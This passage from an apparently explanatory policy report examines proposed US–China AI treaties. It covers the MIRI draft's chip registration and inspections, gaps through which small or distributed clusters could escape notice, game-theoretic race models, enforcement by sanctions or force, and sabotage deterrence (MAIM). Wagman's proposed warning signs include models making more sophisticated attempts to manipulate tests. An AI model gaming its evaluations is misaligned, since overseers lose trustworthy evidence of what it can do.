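| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
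| 1 | 32 years | None |

This order makes sense because most AI chips are in relatively few large sites. But a site with 100,000 chips could pass the limit within hours of the treaty taking effect, so the plan works only if governments have located such sites by then. Scher and colleagues do expect the tracking to start earlier. Their timetable also conflicts with their treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the size threshold, including the smallest.

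After registration, chips would stay in declared facilities that inspectors could reach within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements to help monitor how the chips were used, and chips whose use they couldn't verify would have to be switched off. Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would first submit the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques from an approved list.

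Each country could also face up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year at sites that others found suspicious. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state would also have to accept the individual inspectors. The veto is a serious weakness in a system meant for governments that expect each other to cheat, although using it would look suspicious and the draft lets both powers keep using satellites and spies. The draft also permits lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres, which Scher and colleagues admit other parties may find unfair.

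They don't expect governments to accept all this at once, and describe one hypothetical path with six stages. It begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Next, the two governments would set up secure lines of communication, report to each other every year on their most consequential systems, and give notice of very large training runs. The hotline planned in September 2026 would fit here. They would negotiate limits and test verification methods only after that, and then put the full treaty into force. The last two stages are working out how to make superintelligence safe and then building it.

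### What inspectors could miss

Better algorithms would shrink the two-year margin. If algorithms kept becoming three times more efficient each year despite the research ban, then after two years an unregistered cluster could match today's 10^24-operation models in 81 days. To keep the original margin, the registration threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips, and soon for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

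Developers are also learning to train a single model across many sites. This weakens the assumption that a small cluster is harmless, because several together might do the work of a large one. To address this, the draft counts linked chips as one cluster and restricts research on decentralised training. Inspectors would then have to look for connections between buildings as well as the buildings themselves, and they would have more sites to watch if each site were smaller.

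Checking the research ban may be even harder, and Scher calls it one of the plan's weak points. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track where they were employed, and auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. These measures could reveal a laboratory of several hundred people, but a few mathematicians with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice and might be able to develop a new approach to AI.

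A newer doubt is whether inspectors could check how existing models are used. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for this to matter much. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests that this is no longer a safe assumption. It finds evidence that companies are increasingly automating AI research, though it describes the effect on the speed of progress as less certain. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic reported that its models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. If a model can do useful AI research, inspectors have to know what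 it is working on as well as whether anyone is training its successor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as difficult, since inspectors would have to account for every running copy.

No method can prove that a country has no secret project. Inspectors can confirm that a declared building contains 40,000 chips, but finding nothing at 20 suspicious sites does little to rule out a secret project at a site that nobody suspects. Governments would have to settle for a high chance of catching a violation before it became dangerous. How high that chance should be is a political question, which American and Soviet leaders also faced over nuclear tests.

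### The dispute over test-ban inspections

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, which would also give them a chance to spy. The two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government thought it should accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

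Scher and colleagues cite the same treaty as a precedent for starting with what inspectors can detect. Later agreements support their argument. In 1974 the two countries agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, and START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Today the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. That is the same order of magnitude as the number of data centres above 10 megawatts, which a 2023 estimate put at about 500, including those not used for AI. But START I came 28 years after the quarrel over three or seven inspections, and on current trends AI algorithms would become many times more efficient in a fraction of that time.

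An AI treaty modelled on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would probably cover training in large data centres and leave out small clusters and research on algorithms. This would limit the fastest route to more capable systems for a while. Scher and colleagues would consider it inadequate because they think better algorithms would continue to make AI more capable.

Daley considers a more modest agreement to avoid nasty surprises. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size and let monitors watch it, but both could continue to develop more capable AI. He expects the usual problems of inspection to make one another worse even under this agreement. Better AI tools would help inspectors detect cheating, but would also help them infer secrets from whatever they collected. If the inspected country disclosed less in response, more doubt would remain, and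 opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country could use that doubt to demand more access.

Scher and Thiergart hope that strong verification could help bring about an agreement, while Daley thinks improving one part of the system can make another part worse. Some of the proposed methods could ease his worry. Re-running, for example, might in principle let a verifier confirm that a run stayed below the limit without learning anything else about the model. Daley mentions hardware that could do something similar. As of 2026, engineers have not shown that they can make this secure enough for rival states. If they can, inspections will expose fewer secrets and his argument will be weaker.

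### What researchers were building in 2026

Registries, inspections, satellite surveillance and interviews could begin soon if governments agreed to them. Research in 2026 has therefore focused on tools for finding out what chips are doing without exposing what is on them. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support developing such tools, so that governments could deliberately pace automated AI development.

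Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic between machines, and repeats parts of the computation to check what the chips did. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field's growth, so the published failures from Lucid's site may be more informative than either company's optimism. Amodo's pilot is also far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Amodo says that developers of verification systems still need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, such as that chips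 are only running finished models or that a company is using a model that passed certain tests.

IFP wants the US government to organise this work. It proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The consortium would provide shared hardware for experiments, offer prizes, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programmes. IFP also recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power in other countries without those countries' help.

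## Whether the United States and China could have reason to agree

Inspectors have nothing to check until governments sign an agreement, and many people think the United States and China will never sign one that limits AI. They argue from the rivalry between the two countries, roughly as follows:

1. The first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage over the other.
2. Each country is therefore better off racing, whatever the other does.
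3. Neither can trust the other to keep a promise to hold back.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the first premise in a widely read 2024 essay, writing that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race to AGI. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, relied on the third in September 2026. He said that the Soviet Union's commitments on nuclear weapons could be verified but China's commitments on AI could not: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

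Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing to build AGI is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. They grant for the sake of argument that AGI could arrive soon, but dispute most of the rest of the case for racing.

### Whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage

A decisive advantage means enough superiority to dominate every other country. If AGI took over most work, including scientific research, the country that controlled it could pull ahead in wealth and technology and turn both into military power. Some analysts worry that such a country could find its rival's missile submarines, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so no longer fear nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the rival could protect itself with countermeasures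 that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report his view but add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might let one country dominate others that were far behind, but they doubt that a small lead would be enough. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29.

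A large lead would also be hard to keep. Citing Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so catching up is easier than pushing ahead. A rival could also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state. A government that thought it was about to lose could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

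A small lead could become a large one if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, leaving it with no advantage to use. They admit that none of their points about the advantage is conclusive, and this one will persuade only people who already take loss of control seriously.

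### Whether racing is always the better choice

The second premise is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose each government either races or holds back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Now suppose that any race, whether by one country or both, also has a probability p of causing each side a loss of 10, which could represent a war or AI that nobody controls. This risk lowers each side's expected payoff by 10p whenever either races.

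| What a government does | Payoff without the danger | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does the other | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races while the other holds back | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Holds back while the other races | 1 | 0.5 | –1 |
| Races, and so does the other | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

At p = 5%, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings 3.5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1.5 instead of 0.5 if the other races. So both race and get 1.5 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two governments have reason to agree, since both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would do better still by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

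At p = 20%, racing alone brings 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a government that expects the other to hold back should hold back too. If it expects the other to race, it should also race, because racing brings 0 and holding back brings –1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither government gains by changing course alone. The outcome depends on how confident each government is that the other will hold back. This second game is known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt. The first game becomes the second at p = 10%, where racing alone brings 4 – (10 × 0.1) = 3, the same as mutual restraint.

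The example assumes that each government acts as one person would, chooses once without seeing the other's choice, and cares only about its own average payoff. It also assumes that both governments assign the same values to the outcomes and agree on p, that a second racer does not increase the danger, that mutual restraint removes it completely, and that nobody punishes cheating.

Changing these assumptions can greatly change the result. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, as someone who believes in a decisive advantage might say, the switch would come at 70% instead of 10%. If the loss were 100, as someone who fears human extinction might say, the switch would come at 1%. If a second racer raised the danger by more than ten percentage points, a government would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

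Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the trust dilemma by revising the payoffs themselves. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that the race argument implies, with 3 each for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 2 each for mutual racing. They then make three changes:

- Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, which include hostile AI, misuse by whoever controls it and preventive war.
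- Racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the decisive advantage is doubtful.
- Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers further.

Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter, not their size. But the order depends on how large the dangers are, which supporters of racing dispute.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, in part, that racing would weaken the safety research that is supposed to make racing safe. If development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it. A test showing that a model was dangerous would be of little use to a country that felt unable to stop. The two do not say what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no government is ever in that position, partly because its own restraint makes the rival less likely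 to race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar switch in a more detailed model. Two states each race towards superintelligence or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The model then asks how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before pausing makes sense. For two equally capable states, a pause becomes stable once the cost C reaches

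C = (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 – e^(–0.15 ÷ σ)) × 0.5 – 1

where W is the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything) and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the result is about 1.6. So if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both states race. Above that level they are in a trust dilemma, until at about 8.9 times each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If the loser would keep 30% of the prize, or if σ doubled, the first threshold would fall to about 0.8.

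In the model, a state that is far enough ahead may also pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the United States held back alone to set an example, it might therefore encourage China to speed up.

Roussel and colleagues' "moratorium" resembles slow, careful development more than a ban, because a state that pauses in their model can still win the race, only more safely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the article with Rendall, so the three are not independent judgments.

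Others have reached similar conclusions, however. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is attractive on the assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but that the same assumption makes a race likely to cause a war between great powers. They too call the situation a trust dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) at RAND found that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

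### What Washington and Beijing seem to want

Much of the disagreement about feasibility therefore comes from disagreement about risk. Someone who puts p at 5% thinks each government has good reason to keep racing, while someone who puts it at 20% thinks both could stop if they had enough assurance. These two people may agree about everything else, including how little Washington and Beijing trust each other.

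The governments may not agree on p either. Suppose Washington puts it at 20% and Beijing at 5%. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington would hold back if Beijing did, but it knows Beijing won't, so it races as well. Even two worried governments would race if each believed the other wasn't worried. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief to future work, although they may matter more for US–China talks than anything in the model.

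Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese leaders don't see AI as an existential threat, partly because their companies have too little computing power to automate AI research soon. He says they worry more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* summarises his argument, which he made in The New York Times.

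*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, is more hopeful, but it also starts from the party's wish to stay in power. An out-of-control AI system could cause chaos across China and threaten the party's rule. The report suggests that Beijing probably fears an American company's model more than a Chinese one, because it believes it has its own companies under control. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to want limits on American companies, but that doesn't mean it would accept the same limits at home. The report infers these fears from the party's general behaviour and from speeches by Xi.

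Several analysts doubt that either government wants limits at all. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, concludes from the September 2026 summit that neither intends to slow down. It argues that China would be foolish to accept a ceiling now, because a freeze would preserve an American lead that might otherwise disappear. Chinese models are catching up, and China is adding power stations much faster than the United States. The article also notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has paired his call for pacing with a call for tighter controls on chip exports to China. This objection is more basic than distrust, because the worked example assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and a government that expects to win the race may not.

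Another opinion article, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* in The Indian Express, argues that companies and countries face the same problem. A company that delays a model loses customers to its competitors, and a country that restrains its companies fears falling behind its rival. The article predicts that the two countries will cooperate on narrower matters, especially warning each other about serious incidents. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but she thought Trump and Xi could still make room for later cooperation by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

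Supporters of a treaty dispute the claim that China will never agree. They argue that nobody knows what either government would refuse until they negotiate, and that governments often accept terms they dislike in return for something they want. Washington could offer to relax its controls on chip exports, which Beijing resents. In trade talks, each side arrives with industries it wants to protect and learns during the talks what the other will give up. But the comparison is imperfect, because trade negotiators usually start from a shared wish for more trade. The supporters' argument shows only that a Chinese refusal isn't certain.

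The history of treaties suggests that a shared aim matters more than early agreement on details. American and Soviet leaders disagreed for decades about how to control nuclear weapons, but both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and they kept returning to negotiations. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* presents the safety of the most advanced AI as a similar shared aim today, because an accident or a terrorist attack could harm both countries. The comparison works only if Washington and Beijing come to fear AI as American and Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, and Chan's account suggests that Beijing does not yet.

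### The security dilemma

Two governments that wanted only to be safe could still end up in a race. If one builds up its power for protection, the other can't be sure of its intentions and builds up too. The first takes this as proof of a threat and builds up further. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in a classic 1978 article that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as those for defence.

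AI fits the second of these conditions well, because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so each government has to guess how far ahead the other is. Whether AI favours attackers is less clear. Some analysts expect it to make it easier to create new biological weapons, while others expect it to strengthen defences against hackers.

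Rendall and colleagues fear that this uncertainty could lead to war, since states have sometimes attacked a rival they thought was about to become too strong to resist. They also see reasons to doubt that this would happen here, because both countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly improving itself, and that a race would raise the risk of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Sarah Kreps argues instead, in the RAND collection, that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. One possible reason is that better information from AI would make leaders less likely to misjudge each other.

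Warnings about AI can add to the same suspicion. Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". According to The Week, Chinese leaders see American talk of safety rules as an attempt to hold their country back. A sincere proposal for limits from one government may therefore look like a trick to the other, which would have to believe it for the two to agree.

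Some also dispute whether the race has started. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it had not, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between the two countries, and companies were giving away many leading models. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Americans may have misread China's priorities. Such a mistake could cause a real race, because if the United States races in the belief that China is racing, China then has a reason to start. But even if China's government isn't aiming for superintelligence, Chinese companies are competing hard to improve their models, and an American official would struggle to distinguish that from a race to superintelligence.

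### How much trust an agreement needs

In the worked example, let q be the probability that the other government also holds back. Restraint is then the better choice if 10 × p × q is greater than 1. A government needs to be more than 83% confident that the other will hold back if p is 12%, more than 50% confident if p is 20%, and more than 20% confident if p is 50%. If p is below 10%, no amount of confidence is enough. The trust required falls as the danger rises, so the objection that neither government can trust the other is incomplete. Verification could also make up for some of the missing trust.

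Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks a pact between the United States and China could work without trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she accepts that they will not soon agree about censorship, surveillance or military AI. She thinks they need to agree only on preventing catastrophe, since neither gains if AI escapes control or helps someone build a biological weapon.

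Under her pact, governments would decide in advance which warning signs should make them slow down or pause particular kinds of development, rather than set a permanent limit on the pace of development. These could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. The pause would begin before a model reached a dangerous ability. This would require less of each government than a general halt, and a government that thought the danger remote might sign because it expected never to have to stop. But the same government might dispute the warning signs when they appeared, and some would be visible only to people inside the companies.

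Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible. She wants detection to be likely enough, and the penalty severe enough, that a government does better by keeping the agreement than by cheating. In the worked example, this could produce restraint even at p = 5%, where trust alone cannot. A government that cheats gets 3.5 instead of 3, so the average penalty must exceed 0.5. If inspectors had an even chance of catching it, a penalty worth more than 1 would be enough, provided someone could impose it on the United States or China.

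## Whether an agreement could be enforced

A penalty deters cheating only if someone can impose it. How hard that is depends partly on whether the country signed the agreement. A country might sign and then cheat in secret, or withdraw openly, as most treaties allow. It might also never sign, in which case it has broken no promise and other countries have to decide whether to stop it anyway.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has restricted the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970, ran into all three problems. North Korea hid plutonium production from inspectors while it was a member, then withdrew, and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own weapons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the MIRI draft, credits the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But the paper considers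 a single superintelligence about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, which implies that an AI treaty could not allow even one such failure.

### What each means could reach

| Means | A party that cheats | A party that withdraws | A state that never joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips | Stops new supplies after detection, but hidden chips keep running | Weak unless the country gives up the chips it has | Strong if the country can't make its own |
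| Trade sanctions | Possible once others accept the evidence | Possible without any proof of cheating | Possible, though the country has broken no promise |
| Conditional market access | Hurts companies that sell abroad, but not secret military projects | The same | The same, and gives the country a reason to join |
| Sabotage or military force | Attackers must first find the hidden site | Can reach known sites | Can reach known sites |

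Denying chips to outsiders is the least violent of the strong measures. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the treaty. They could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but before selling the machines they would have to consider whether the buyer might divert them or later withdraw. Selling outsiders other advanced chips, including the processors in modern phones, would also require permission. These restrictions would give most governments a strong reason to join. They would put less pressure on China, which is building its own chip industry, and very little on the United States, whose companies design most AI chips.

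Sanctions have a mixed record. The UN Security Council imposed them on Iran several times and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. It also imposed them on North Korea, which kept its nuclear weapons. Sanctions on the United States or China would greatly harm the countries that imposed them, so they are a more realistic threat against smaller economies.

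Under conditional market access, a group of countries could let foreign developers sell AI there only if their home governments had joined the agreement and were complying with it. An American company that earned much of its revenue in Europe would then have a reason to lobby the US government to join. But military laboratories have no foreign customers, and the US government could retaliate with tariffs. In the version of the MIRI draft described earlier, Scher and colleagues prefer to reward countries that join, which could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes.

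A country could use sabotage or military force to destroy another country's data centre whether or not that country had signed an agreement, but it would have to know where the data centre was and be willing to risk a war.

### The MIRI draft's enforcement articles

Article XI of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement covers suspected cheating. A country that suspects another notifies it, and the accused country must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar explanation. Scher and colleagues shortened the deadline because AI develops so quickly, and they say it may need to be shorter still. By their figures, a hidden cluster of about 2,300 H100 chips could reach the draft's training limit in five days.

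If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council decides whether the country broke the agreement. It can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". Inspections need the consent of both the United States and China. If a finding of cheating needed it too, either country could block a ruling against itself.

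Article XII avoids this problem by letting any member act without the council's approval. A member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to, may hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The council reviews the action afterwards. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency the member must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The member must publicly state its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. All members, including the target if it belongs to the agreement, promise not to retaliate.

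Most treaties do not state threats like these. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows the consequences. Writing the threats down also let them add limits on misuse. They want force to be available because some governments may wrongly see superintelligence as a prize, and the danger of building it would not deter them.

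Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these precedents are weak evidence of what would happen if China bombed a data centre in Texas. China probably could not rely on America's promise not to retaliate.

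Article XV lets a country withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They think the terms are necessary because if one country withdrew to race for superintelligence, others could follow.

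A government leaving in order to race would want to keep its chips, so in practice Article XV relies on the threat of force in Article XII. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger alternatives. The United States and China could fit each other's clusters with switches that let either permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Or countries could put their most important data centres on the territory of third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. Each option would make leaving harder, but would also give rivals power over a country's AI industry from the first day.

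When a great power has broken a treaty, the other side has sometimes responded by withdrawing. The United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. Withdrawing from an AI agreement would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

The draft also leaves most AI chips intact so that people can keep using today's models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement could therefore move quickly, before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others much longer to intervene.

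### Deterrence by sabotage

Article XII puts into law what states might do without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that fear of sabotage could deter all of them from making one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

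Their argument starts from the decisive advantage described in the previous section. Rivals could not rely on a promise by the leading country to use this advantage peacefully, so they would rather disrupt its project than wait.

They could also disrupt it, according to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper. Data centres for advanced AI are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could protect itself against all this, but doing so would slow it down.

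*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such a standoff may arise by default. The threats would escalate in steps, from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. These attacks might never happen, because the threat alone could make states avoid provocative projects.

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch its nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. But under MAIM, a state sabotages a project because it fears what the project will produce, not to punish an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject comparisons that fault MAIM for lacking a sure means of retaliation. They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

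The threat of sabotage under MAIM could also support a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can both detect violations and stop them. Governments also won't quickly open their data centres to inspectors without a strong reason, and the fear of being attacked by mistake could give them one. Like military force, the threat applies equally to states that break the treaty, leave it or never join. However, only a few states have the hackers or missiles to carry it out against a major power.

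### Whether rivals could see a project in time

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies would know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and order an attack. Or they might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips and do nothing until China had won. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, which suggests that they could well miss such an algorithm.

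Spying can also make matters worse. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the target can't tell monitoring from theft. And if each government expects the other to attack when a breakthrough looks near, each has a reason to attack first. Arnold still considers MAIM a necessary starting point and wants governments to watch more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy.

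Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it doesn't show that spies could see enough for deterrence to work. They also propose a line that should be easier to recognise than "AGI". States would threaten sabotage when a rival began an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research on the next generation of AI.

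David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, objects that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report his objection, reply that most projections allow months to years, and that better monitoring would let states draw earlier lines. Their line is hard to apply because companies are automating AI research gradually, a difficulty that Wildeford and Delaney call a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but if AI did 60% of the research one year and 80% the next, a rival would struggle to say which year justified an attack.

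### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney mainly doubt whether a state would dare to carry out its threat. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders planning to sabotage an American project would have to weigh that risk, and they might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The sabotage might also fail, since the developer could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. Finally, firing missiles at a data centre would be an act of war against what people consider an ordinary business activity.

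Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point to a different weakness, which is that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop its project. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country that stops loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because both lose the project.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a government, that losing the project is worth 0, and that sabotage succeeds 80% of the time. Carrying on is then worth 2 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the government carries on. To deter it, successful sabotage would have to bring a further loss of more than 2.5, because an 80% chance of losing 2.5 cancels out the average gain of 2. If sabotage succeeded only half the time, the further loss would have to exceed 10.

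Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that a government that raced on would face further losses. It would have to spend heavily to protect its project even if nobody attacked it. It would also reveal its intentions, and rivals could then justify harsher measures. They add that threats can slow a race without stopping it, for instance by steering a country away from the riskiest methods. They expect views of what is normal to change as officials come to understand the danger, much as nuclear deterrence became accepted though it would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also deny that a threat has to be precise. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

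That example supports deterrence in general, but it also strengthens Wildeford and Delaney's case. If fear of nuclear retaliation keeps China from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep China from attacking an American data centre.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state with poor intelligence might strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but again blame the race rather than their proposal. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They propose that states discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, and begin with small acts of sabotage as warnings. This might work between governments that want to avoid a war. In a crisis, though, the victim of a cyberattack may not know whether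 it is a warning or the start of something larger.

Some of the same RAND scholars have proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it. But the strategy doesn't aim to limit the pace of AI, so it would make a failed agreement less dangerous without enforcing one. It would also make the American project harder for anyone else to stop.

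### The Security Council's veto

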